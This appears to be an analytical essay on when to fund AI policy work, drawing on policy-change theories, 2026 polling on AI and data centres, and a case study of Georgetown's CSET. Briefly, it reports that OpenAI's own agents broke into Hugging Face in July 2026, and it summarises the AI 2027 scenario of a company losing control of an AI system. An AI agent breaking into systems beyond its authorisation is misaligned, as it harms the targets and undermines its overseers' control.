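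This advice supports the urgency argument but also complicates it. Softening takes years, so a funder that waits for signs of a window and then pays for a quick proposal may get one that nobody in Congress has heard of. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when officials know a solution exists, so a good proposal could help open a window as well as make use of one. Both points favour starting policy research early, even if the research is slow.

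A funder persuaded by Baumgartner and Jones would spend more on changing how people see an issue and on getting new bodies to decide it. For AI, this might mean funding lawsuits, reporting on accidents, or groups that work with state governments. Most of this work wouldn't count against a charity's lobbying limit, though a campaign for a state bill would. Federal preemption matters a great deal in this theory because it would close all fifty states as venues for AI policy.

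The theories differ most over how moderate a proposal has to be. In Kingdon's account, specialists soften an ambitious idea until they can accept it. As Cairney and Jones explain, Baumgartner and Jones think proposals need less softening where a new venue has no commitment to the existing policy. A think tank that spends years making its plan acceptable to the current AI policy community could therefore be wasting part of its effort if people outside that community end up making the decision. But officials new to a subject may also make worse choices, and funders already worry that regulation could do harm.

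The two theories also give different impressions of what follows a missed window. In Kingdon's theory, advocates can try again when another window opens, but Social Security's supporters had to wait eleven years for major reform. In the last section's calculation, research became the better choice once a second window was likely enough. A second window after eleven years, however, is little help to someone who expects transformative AI in five. Funders with short timelines should therefore consider how long the gap might be as well as how likely another window is.

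Neither theory can predict when a burst of policy change will come. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs are "surfers waiting for the big wave", who can be ready for it but can't make it. Jones and colleagues compare policy change to earthquakes. Geologists know roughly how often large ones happen compared with small ones, but they can't predict a particular one. Similar knowledge about policy change can help a funder decide how much to hold in reserve for sudden opportunities, but not which year to spend it.

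### How well the theories stand up

The main complaint about multiple streams is that most researchers use it loosely. Michael Jones (not the Bryan Jones of punctuated equilibrium) led a review of publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon. Cairney and Jones report that only 311 of the 1,933 publications applied the theory. Of these, 88% relied on qualitative methods, about a third discussed all five of its main concepts, and 39 stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones then read 41 articles, most of them from another expert's list of good examples, and found that only three tested hypotheses.

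Two of the three are Howlett's study of Canada and a survey about preventing violence in Texas schools. The Texas researchers found that the problem and policy streams weren't separate, because the same people took part in both. That may often be true of AI, where a few organisations study the dangers, publicise them and draft the rules. A study of China found that a proposal's technical infeasibility helped bring about change, almost the opposite of what Kingdon would expect. Cairney and Jones think the theory is popular partly because it is easy to use, since a researcher can read one book and write a case study.

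A more serious objection is that a researcher who starts with a new law and works backwards will nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a politician who wanted to act, and can then say that a window opened. Testing the theory would require describing in advance what an open window looks like, then counting how often no new law followed. Social Security in the 1940s seems to have had all three for most of a decade without Congress acting. If the only evidence that the politics stream wasn't ready is that Congress didn't act, the theory hasn't explained the inaction.

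Punctuated equilibrium is easier to test because it predicts the shape of a distribution, and the evidence for that shape is strong. Its critics say it undervalues gradual change. Logging rules in the forests of the Pacific Northwest, for example, changed fundamentally through a long series of adjustments as demands to protect endangered species grew. Annual figures can hide this kind of change because no single year stands out. Medicare spending rose fairly steadily from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, while housing assistance jumped from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975.

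In US budget data from 1947 to 2014, about 65% of annual changes belong to runs of four or more years in the same direction, but large jumps are about as common within these runs as outside them. L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to single extreme cases than ordinary kurtosis, is 0.584 for changes within the runs and 0.574 for the rest, compared with 0.123 for a normal distribution. The programmes that grew most had both long runs of growth and at least one sudden increase. This gives funders a reason to keep paying for work on an issue between policy windows, because policy may still be moving.

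### Windows in the AI debate

People who write about AI policy mostly borrow from Kingdon, and mostly his point about being ready. The newsletter writer gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, cites the theory to argue that safety advocates need short proposals and long-standing relationships with congressional staff before an AI crisis. *You Yes You Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* gives much the same advice without the theory. These writers usually hope for a warning shot, a visible AI accident or misuse, short of catastrophe, that could change policy. In Kingdon's terms, a warning shot acts mainly on the problem stream. It doesn't produce a workable proposal, and it may not change the views of the party in power.

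gabsherm supports the argument with three crises after which Congress passed laws that drew on earlier proposals. All three are cases where preparation worked. They would be more convincing beside a list of crises for which people had prepared and nothing happened. gabsherm also notes that in each case the law came out of relationships inside government, which makes them better evidence for placement than for outside advocacy. Opponents can prepare too. By gabsherm's count there are more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, and a sudden window would be just as open to them.

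*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who want radical change should be flexible and wait for opportunities. It warns against asking officials to move the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians treat as acceptable, because this is slow and "almost never works". Baumgartner and Jones would probably disagree. Nuclear power's critics changed what the public and officials thought of it before Congress broke up the Commission, partly by avoiding the officials least likely to listen. AI advocates who only wait for a crisis give up the chance to change opinion beforehand.

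Some writers use "window" differently. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warned of a "closing window of opportunity" because AI policy was a new field that would become more rigid as interests and ways of describing the issue settled. This is closer to the creation of a policy monopoly than to Kingdon's windows, which close because attention moves elsewhere. A funder who believes Stix and Maas has a stronger reason to hurry, since an early mistake could last until the next major upheaval. But Kingdon's theory doesn't support that belief, and citing him to claim that there will be only one chance combines two conflicting ideas.

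AI policy also changes between bursts. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of US state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. It follows the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought governments mostly proceed by small revisions. The researchers interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and read the state's rules alongside documents from 18 other states. North Carolina's agencies already had to keep track of the AI they used, but specific rights for residents to challenge an AI decision were still only recommendations. The state's plan gave each recommendation an owner and a date. Whether those rights take effect will depend on officials who keep working on them after the plan has left the news, and advice about the first days of a crisis is of little use to those officials.

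## Forecasts of when AI would become a major political issue

The theories of Kingdon and of Baumgartner and Jones don't predict when the next policy window will open, so a funder that wants to time its grants needs a forecast of salience, meaning how much attention voters and politicians give an issue. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can't replace this, because governments may act well before then, as President Biden did in 2023, or may give the subject little attention until its effects have spread through the economy.

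### How precise the forecast has to be

The earlier comparison of two grants gives an idea of the precision needed. Research on institutions, worth 3 units to placement's 1, was the better choice if the only window had more than a one-in-three chance of opening after year 5. Suppose that a window that is still closed has the same chance *h* of opening in each year. Research pays off only if the window stays closed through years 2, 3, 4 and 5, so

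*p* = (1 − *h*)⁴

If *h*, the yearly chance that AI becomes a major issue, is 10%, *p* is 0.66 and research is worth 1.97 units, about twice as much as placement. If *h* is 30%, *p* is 0.24 and research is worth only 0.72 units. The two grants are worth the same when *h* is about 24%. With these numbers, a funder needs to know only whether *h* is above or below that threshold, not the year in which AI will become a major issue. A prediction without a date or a probability isn't enough to determine this.

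Small errors in these forecasts can matter. Biden signed his executive order on AI four years and nine months after Open Philanthropy recommended the Georgetown grant. A five-year study that started with the grant would have finished about three months after the order.

### What people predicted

Open Philanthropy correctly predicted in 2019 that demands for government action on AI would become more frequent. Gaikwad and colleagues found that the number of state AI laws has grown quickly, and state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by June. But almost any increase would have confirmed the prediction, and it didn't indicate whether *h* was 10% or 30%. It was a reasonable basis for founding a think tank, which can be useful over a long range of dates, but a poor one for choosing between a one-year and a five-year project.

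Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more specific. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 as officials began to feel what was happening. He also expected some form of government project to build general AI by 2027 or 2028. The first prediction looks fairly good. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported in early December 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to treat AI development as a national emergency, and that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow it down. However, President Trump still resisted anything that could hinder the industry, and the accord he had signed with AI executives in September was voluntary. The second prediction isn't due yet.

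*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a leak in October 2027. The press learns from a memo that a leading company has lost control of a powerful AI system, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Pollsters can check that figure, but the scenario is one detailed guess at how events might go, so being wrong by a few months would not count for much against it. Its account of the cause is easier to test. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected many people to dislike AI before the leak, partly because of jobs, but in their story the danger from advanced AI makes the subject a top political issue.

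Many people who work on AI safety expect a sudden change of this kind, though not all of them give a date. *You Yes You Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* is one example of this expectation. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht doubts that such hopes are specific enough to plan around. He wrote the undated essay after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

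Leicht thinks AI could make great progress without any politically useful shock. Safeguards may stop small-scale misuse, so the first visible harm could come from a determined group and be very large. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses might appear as slightly fewer openings each year, with no single month bad enough to make the news.

Leicht also thinks people could fail to connect a shock with AI. After a serious cyberattack, the public would first see frozen screens and power cuts, and would learn much later, if ever, how the attackers had used AI. By then the government might have tightened security rules for power companies and lost interest. A shock could also draw attention to an issue that AI policy specialists consider minor. His examples are a faked video that causes a stock market panic, and a wave of job losses, after which politicians would call in unions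 and employers instead of people who study advanced AI. He expects the first such event to matter most, because politicians will already have taken positions by the time of the second. This is the case in the earlier calculation where early decisions reduce the value of a later window.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, asked in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% chose AI and data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed on AI, at 7% and 5%.

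The most recent predictions come from advocates, who have reason to sound hopeful and did not give dates. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of leading AI developers, told AP in December that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states were passing laws. Phil Aroneanu, whose group wants to halt frontier AI development, told AP that he expected the opposition to regulation to "break dramatically".

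### What voters told pollsters

Whether AI had become a major issue by the November 2026 midterms depends a great deal on how the survey question was asked. Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts to choose the one issue that Congress should make its top priority (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). Daniller, Cerda and colleagues let voters say in their own words which issue they most wanted candidates to talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Pew Research Center, 2026). *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports how important voters said each of 16 issues was to their vote.

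Exit polls asked people who had just voted how much particular issues had affected their choice. NBC's poll asked about AI and data centres together, and Gage reports its result in *The AI factions* (2026), citing the news site Politico. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) covers a poll that asked about AI data centres.

| Poll in 2026 | Form of the question | Result for AI or data centres | Comparison |
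|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | Choose one priority for Congress | AI: 1% | Government corruption: 15% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | Name one issue in your own words | AI: below 4% | Economic issues: 29% |
| Hartig, October | Rate each of 16 issues | AI: 44% "very important", 11th of 16 | Economy: 84% |
| NBC exit poll, November, in Gage | Rate as a factor in your vote | AI and data centres: 56% crucial or major | |
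| CBS News exit poll, November | Rate as a factor in your vote | Data centres: major for over half | |

These results are consistent. Voters who rate issues one at a time can call AI very important along with the economy, health care and eight other things, but voters almost never choose AI when they can pick only one issue. The single-choice question is the better measure of whether AI is anyone's main concern, while the ratings are more useful for judging whether a candidate's position on AI might lose votes.

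AI was not the top issue on election day. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues. The congressional staff had correctly predicted that prices and the economy would dominate, but only 5% of them had expected democracy to be among voters' top three issues. Their error on democracy shows that even people whose job is to follow voters can badly misjudge a major issue six months ahead.

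Pew's two surveys are weak evidence of whether concern about AI jumped after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pew interviewed people for the report by Daniller and colleagues from 6 to 12 July, before the break-in became public, but its October survey asked a different kind of question. The surveys do limit how large the effect can have been, because the break-in did not make AI the first concern of most voters within four months, even though newspapers covered it widely.

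The attack doesn't settle the argument over shocks, since it did no obvious harm to the general public and was far smaller than the shocks that a reader of the checklist essay had in mind. It fits Leicht's view that narrowly avoided disasters have little political effect, but not his worry that people would fail to recognise AI as the cause. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. A criminal group would have no reason to do the same, so AI's role in a criminal cyberattack might still go unrecognised.

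### Data centres, jobs and advanced AI

The 56% in the NBC poll is the best figure supporting the claim that AI has become a major political issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) uses the poll this way, saying that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy, although it adds that the mandate's shape is unclear. But NBC's question covered both AI and data centres, so the 56% would include people worried about losing control of advanced AI as well as people worried about a building site near their house.

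The NBC poll alone can't separate concern about data centres from concern about advanced AI, so the share of voters who cared mainly about advanced AI could be anywhere from zero to 56%. The CBS poll narrows this a little, because more than half of voters called data centres a major factor when the question didn't include AI in general. If the two polls were directly comparable, mentioning AI as well would have added fewer than six points. Many people could still have worried about both, since each voter counts only once. But concern about data centres could explain nearly all of the NBC result, and concern about advanced AI need not explain any of it.

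Opposition to data centres is strong and in many places local. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published by Gallup in May, reported that seven in ten Americans opposed one near them, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Pew's October survey found that 61% disliked political leaders who back local data centres. In November, by Gage's count, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, across ten states. According to CBS News, Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate race in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor in Texas, made data centres a central part of their campaigns.

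Many of the concerns about data centres have little to do with transformative AI. Earlier CBS polling found that people thought data centres were bad for the environment and used up local resources, though more expected them to help than to harm local tax revenue. A legislator could address much of this concern with rules on where companies may build, how much water they may use and who pays for new power lines, none of which would require anyone to test an AI model.

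Still, voters connect AI with data centres. In the CBS exit poll, most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and these voters opposed a data centre in their community. Those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Data centres may be the part of the AI industry that people can vote on, and some may have used their vote to object to AI as a whole. The poll can't show how many did so, or which harms they had in mind.

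Worry about jobs could make AI a major political issue. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found in September that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% in Gallup's figures a year earlier. Most workers still weren't worried, but seven points is a large rise for one year, and it happened without a wave of layoffs that would count as a shock. This resembles the slow process Leicht described, though workers seem to have noticed it earlier than he feared.

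The best evidence of concern about advanced AI itself comes from a September poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". AP also wrote that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. The concern is widespread, but people can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools, electricity bills or loss of control. They can also agree with a poll statement without giving up anything else, as they would have to when choosing a candidate.

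Most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This suggests that opposing data centres was not enough to make many people change parties, even though more than half of all voters called the issue a major factor. It isn't a perfect test, because some of those candidates may have opposed data centres too.

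Voters also had not decided which party to trust on AI. In July, 51% of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure for any of the 12 issues in the survey, ahead of the budget deficit at 33%. Another 23% agreed with Republicans and 22% with Democrats. By November, most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, according to CBS News. But Gage notes that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, which makes it hard to separate the effect of any one issue, or of AI groups' spending, from the national swing.

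Advanced AI has risen further as a priority among politicians. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. AP described bills on independent testing, incident reporting and a way to switch systems off. The White House had different priorities. Its legislative framework, published in March, asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. A Georgetown analyst suggested to AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework.

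### How the forecasts did, and what they can time

Open Philanthropy was right in 2019 about the direction of events, and Aschenbrenner was roughly right about when officials would begin to worry. Some people expected one disaster to put AI at the top of politics. That has not happened, although some of them gave no deadline and the deadline in the *AI 2027* scenario is October 2027. In that scenario, 20% of people name AI as their top issue, about twenty times the 1% in Navigator's May poll. The comparison is rough because Navigator surveyed only competitive districts and gave people a list of issues.

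Leicht came closest to predicting the cause. He argued that public attention might settle on something AI policy specialists had not prepared for, and it settled largely on data centres. He did not name data centres, though, and they became prominent as opposition grew with companies' attempts to build in more places, rather than through a single shock. He also underestimated how well the existing specialists would keep their position, at least so far. A caucus with "safety" in its name suggests that newcomers have not displaced them.

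Another surprise came after the election. AP reported that the sense of urgency in Congress grew in early December, when lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive over a security scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. Lau and colleagues describe how the scandal gave new force to bills restricting exports of AI chips to China, which members could attach to the annual defence bill. Groups that had already drafted chip rules could use this opening, but it was much less useful to groups with a plan for testing models. A forecast that AI would be a major issue by the end of 2026 would have been correct, but neither group could have used it to predict which of them was about to be useful.

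This difference matters for grants that depend on a particular window. A ready-made proposal on electricity prices suits the politics of data centres, but one on dangerous AI capabilities may not. The second might still pass as part of a larger bill, since Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs attach their solutions to whatever legislation is advancing. But relying on this is risky, because a window can also close once officials think they have dealt with the problem. If Congress passes a law on data centres and calls it AI regulation, members may feel they have responded to the 56% and move on to other issues.

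Opinion polls are also a late signal for some kinds of work. The Biden order and the British summit of 2023 came about three years before the NBC exit poll, and AI was still the first priority of only 1% of voters in competitive districts in May 2026. Officials almost certainly did not need voters to put AI first before acting. A funder that planned in 2019 to start hiring once AI became voters' top issue would not have started yet. Polls are more useful for timing a public campaign, which has to persuade legislators that their constituents care.

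For placement and research, a funder would learn more from forecasts of officials' behaviour, such as the chance that Congress passes a law on testing advanced AI models in a given year. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which score people's probability estimates for accuracy, can handle such questions if the wording is exact. A question about voters would need to name the poll and the date, and ask about AI separately from data centres. The forecasts could replace the guess for *h* in the earlier calculation. At 24% a year, a quick grant and a slow one are about equally good, so forecasts ranging from 10% to 40% would be a reason to fund some of each.

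## CSET, a think tank founded before the demand arrived

A permanent institution eases the choice between quick and slow grants, because it can publish from its first year and still have experienced staff in its fifth. The main example in AI policy is Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy published its doubts about its grant to CSET at the start, so readers can compare them with what happened.

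### The grants

Luke Muehlhauser investigated all three of Open Philanthropy's large grants to CSET. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced the first on 28 February, the day Georgetown made the centre public. The Hewlett Foundation gave smaller sums, including a renewal recorded in Longterm Wiki's *CSET (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) — Grant Received* (2026).

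| Date | Funder | Amount | Term or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | Five years, to launch CSET |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2 million | Two years, for the CyberAI programme |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.9 million | Three years, general support |
| 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3 million | Renewal for CyberAI |
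| December 2023 | Hewlett Foundation | $300,000 | Two years |
| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | One year |

Open Philanthropy's three grants total $101.9 million. In 2021 CSET announced an increase of $42 million, about $3 million more than the published August grant, and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. Dewey Murdick, then its director, said the money let researchers choose important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". For its narrower first grant, the Hewlett Foundation asked for work on four subjects: an introduction to AI and cybersecurity, AI in attack, AI in defence, and the risk of accidents in cyber operations.

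### Why Matheny, national security and Georgetown

Jason Matheny, the founding director, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation in private conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy. He suited Open Philanthropy better than most former intelligence officials would have, because he had worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that supports research into growing meat from cells. Open Philanthropy thought he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

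Most of the founding team had held senior posts in government or worked close to it. Murdick had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, and then at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Jamie Baker had been a chief judge of the military appeals court. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing. The team's experience gave the new organisation some of the trust that usually takes years to earn.

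Open Philanthropy chose national security because it agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that officials in that field often cared too much about staying ahead in technology. A lead doesn't prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which come from a whole system rather than any one part of it. He gave the First World War as an example. For AI, Open Philanthropy was worried about arms races, and about first strikes by a country that feared losing its weapons. It thought that the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these dangers much worse, and that better advice could make officials take them seriously.

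Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Toner for ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, agrees that Matheny was essential but remembers CSET's purpose differently. He thinks CSET exists only because funders trusted Matheny, who persuaded them that China's rapid progress in AI was a security risk. In his account, the funders had paid too little attention to competition with China, whereas Open Philanthropy's published worry was that officials were too focused on winning it.

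CSET's work has served both purposes. It has studied AI accidents, ways of testing AI systems, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's advice too much. It also held a symposium in April 2025 called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", and later contributed research to the debate over controls on chip exports to China. Well-informed officials may be less likely to get into a conflict by accident, or they may compete harder. Muehlhauser wrote about this kind of sign uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a grant does good or harm, in 2020, after he had investigated a grant to CSET.

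One of CSET's goals was to prepare students and faculty for policy jobs, which is easier at Georgetown than at a free-standing institute. The 2019 grant text includes no separate argument for putting the centre inside a university. By 2021 more than 70 student research assistants had worked on CSET's reports, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper.

### How urgent the 2019 case was

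Open Philanthropy called the grant the best chance it could expect "for some time" to fill an important gap, because Matheny was available to run the centre. He had left IARPA in 2018 and could easily have taken another job if nobody had financed a think tank for him. Even a funder who thought transformative AI was fifty years away would have had to decide in 2019 whether to back him. Open Philanthropy also forecast in 2019 that demands for government action would grow, but it put no date on this and did not claim that governments would listen only briefly.

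Open Philanthropy also thought the risks of advanced AI were so speculative and poorly understood that the grant "could easily" be too early to produce useful advice, and it worried about premature regulation. A funder that expected the decisive window within two or three years would probably have listed being too late among the risks.

The public text may understate how much timelines mattered. CSET's staff reviewed it before publication, and a new centre that wanted to be heard by generals and congressional staff had little to gain from a funder's speculation about transformative AI. Open Philanthropy referred readers to its blog for the broader case. Karnofsky argued there in 2016 for starting early but not rushing, and the five-year grant fits that argument well.

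Matheny thought the demand already existed. In a press report of the launch, reposted as Webiography's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2024), he said there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply". Toner, however, told ChinaTalk that when the founders described an organisation devoted to emerging technology and national security, people asked whether it would have "like, four people". Both could be right, since officials may have wanted the analysis even though few people expected that officials would need fifty analysts.

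### Data, translation and briefings

CSET has a larger data team than most Washington think tanks, including data scientists, software engineers, and survey and translation specialists. Much of its work is bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. Its Map of Science, for example, groups research papers into clusters so that users can see which fields are growing and which countries lead them. Such work requires entity resolution, which means recognising, for instance, that "DeepMind" and "Google London" both belong to Google. Toner told ChinaTalk that language models, which CSET had tested carefully for this task, did it much better than earlier methods.

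For example, in a 2025 study of the Chinese military, researchers collected nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards, used language models to extract information from them, and checked the results. The suppliers they identified included newer vendors as well as the traditional state-owned contractors. An official could use these findings to decide which companies to put under export controls, which an essay on Chinese strategy wouldn't help with.

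CSET translates material that few of its American readers could otherwise use. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 documents, most of them Chinese, and published 192, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan. Each published translation includes a short summary, a description of the source and notes on terminology. Another tool, Scout, uses machine translation and language models to summarise Chinese technology news, and people check the results. Other think tanks have since taken up parts of this approach. Toner named the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which she said now does more translation and data visualisation, and RAND, which has a large programme on emerging technology.

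CSET's staff seek out the people working on an issue, brief them, and help congressional offices with legislation. Toner said that when the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment in Chinese technology, CSET asked officials how they would implement the controls and whether they had the information to do it. Asking such questions is closer to research on institutions than to advocacy, because it tests whether a government could carry out a policy it already favours.

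The third part of CSET's model is its people. By August 2021, former CSET staff worked for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and current staff held fellowships in both the executive and legislative branches. Some alumni later founded fellowship programmes of their own.

### Output, and whether it came too early

By August 2021, 31 months after the first grant, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. In its report on its first five years, CSET (2023) counted 63 full-time staff and more than 250 reports. Both totals average roughly 50 reports a year. In 2023 it gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times. It also claimed more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers", but this figure includes over 300 media interviews and quotes. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists more than 80 pieces of analysis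 and hundreds of briefings that year, and describes AGORA, a new public archive of AI laws and standards.

These numbers measure CSET's activity but not whether its advice was useful, which was the first of Open Philanthropy's doubts. The best evidence of usefulness is the research CSET did before the public took an interest in a subject. CSET published a study of language models and disinformation in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT's release, and held a workshop with OpenAI and Stanford that October. In March 2023 its researchers briefed the White House science office on the report that followed. CSET also says its work on AI chips came out a year before the pandemic's semiconductor shortage made headlines.

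CSET chose these examples itself, and other early work has held up less well. *AI and Compute* argued that growth in the computing power used for AI was slowing, and a later CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers concluded that people were the main resource. Technology companies have since spent far more on computing power for AI. An official who relied on this work might have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

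The timing of the grant still looks good in one respect. When Congress wanted to understand ChatGPT in early 2023, CSET already had about 60 staff who had worked on AI policy for years. Murdick testified before a House committee that June and a Senate subcommittee in September. If the same organisation had been founded when ChatGPT came out and had grown at the same pace, it would have reached 50 staff around June 2025, five months after President Trump revoked the Biden order. This estimate probably overstates the advantage of founding CSET early, because money and applicants were easier to find after ChatGPT, and an established institution such as RAND could expand more quickly than a new one could start.

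Open Philanthropy's second worry, that CSET would bring on premature regulation, is harder to judge. CSET says that ChatGPT set off the surge of interest among policymakers and that CSET staff then helped officials respond. That seems plausible, and Congress didn't pass a broad AI law. But the 2022 export controls on advanced chips were a major government intervention in AI, and CSET says its research helped inform thinking about how to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment. Whether that intervention was premature depends on one's view of the controls.

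### Matheny leaves

Open Philanthropy had warned that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It still named him as CSET's leader when it added $8 million in January 2021. In March he left for the Biden White House, where he worked on technology and national security for the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He became president of RAND in 2022.

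Murdick took over as director. That August, about five months after Matheny left, Open Philanthropy recommended the $38.9 million grant, which came to about $13 million a year, up from $11 million under the original grant. The published description of the new grant doesn't mention the change of director, so it is unclear whether the funder reconsidered and was reassured or simply continued its support. Murdick, who had been on the founding team, called the 2019 money "basically a risk" in The Hoya and described the new grant as validation.

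Matheny's departure fit one of CSET's goals, which was to prepare its staff for important government jobs, even though the warning had described it as a danger to the grant. Few jobs in technology policy matter more than the one he took. A funder that builds an institution around someone governments want to hire should expect to lose that person when the institution's subject becomes important. CSET survived his departure partly because other members of its founding team could run it, and a smaller group built around one well-known expert might not have survived.

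### How independent it is

CSET describes itself as independent of government, funders and ideology. For most of its history it depended heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy. Its 2023 report gives a range for each gift. Even if every other donor gave the most its range allows, Open Philanthropy supplied about 82% of the total.

CSET's staff didn't adopt the main concern of the programme that funded them. Toner told ChinaTalk that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will soon match people at nearly everything. Schneider, who had named CSET his think tank of the year in 2022, called it ideologically neutral and noted that it had never published a prediction that such AI would arrive in 2027. *AI and Compute* is further evidence of independence, since it weakened the case that such AI would arrive soon. The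 funder evidently did not dictate CSET's conclusions, but it also had little control over whether the work would reduce the risks it cared most about.

According to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a wiki article, BGI, a Chinese genetics company that CSET had studied, threatened to sue for libel over a CSET report. Georgetown at first refused to cover the legal risk and later agreed to. A university's reputation helps a think tank get a hearing, but here the university hesitated to protect a researcher. Researchers who expect such a delay may avoid naming companies, which would damage CSET's most useful work, much of which depends on naming suppliers.

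Technology companies have become more prominent among CSET's donors. The 2024 list included Microsoft, Google Research and a safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In 2025 Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave at least $1 million, Apple gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Apple's and Nvidia's gifts are too small to give them much leverage over a centre of this size, though any gift from Nvidia is awkward for researchers who write about chip controls. CSET researchers still argued in *The Hill* that year against a moratorium on state AI laws, though much of the industry wanted one.

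### CSET in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's 2021 money was meant to last through 2025. In 2023 Murdick wrote that CSET would diversify its funding, but the results two years later were modest. CSET (2026), its report on 2025, names 13 donors, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The low ends of the donors' ranges add up to at least $2.4 million, while Open Philanthropy's three grants come to about $14.6 million a year if spread evenly over 2019 to 2025. The gap may be smaller, because the two largest gifts have no stated upper limit. The list also covers only gifts made in 2025, so their absence doesn't prove that the relationship had ended. But CSET had not publicly replaced its main funder in 2025, when Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to AI safety.

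Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, replacing Murdick. She was well known as a former OpenAI board member. Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025) introduced her as a leader of the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. In an interview with *Fast Company*, summarized by CSET, she described CSET as a 50-person team. That is fewer than the 63 full-time staff it had in 2023, although the two figures may count staff differently.

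She still had the interim title in April 2026, when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator, she recommended that AI companies share information about threats and watch for misuse of their models, to protect AI technology from theft. Much of CSET's other recent work is about defence. *Outpaced*, from August 2026, examines why the federal government takes so long to approve secure software for the military, and in September the centre advertised for someone to lead its research on AI in national security.

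CSET also plans to do more work on the most advanced AI systems. Toner told ChinaTalk that the gap between existing AI and hypothetical future systems had narrowed enough for CSET to apply its usual evidence-based methods. In July 2025 it held a private workshop on AI that automates AI research, which CSET considered a central topic among AI insiders but largely missing from policy debate. The experts disagreed strongly, so CSET described where they agreed and what data might resolve their disagreements.

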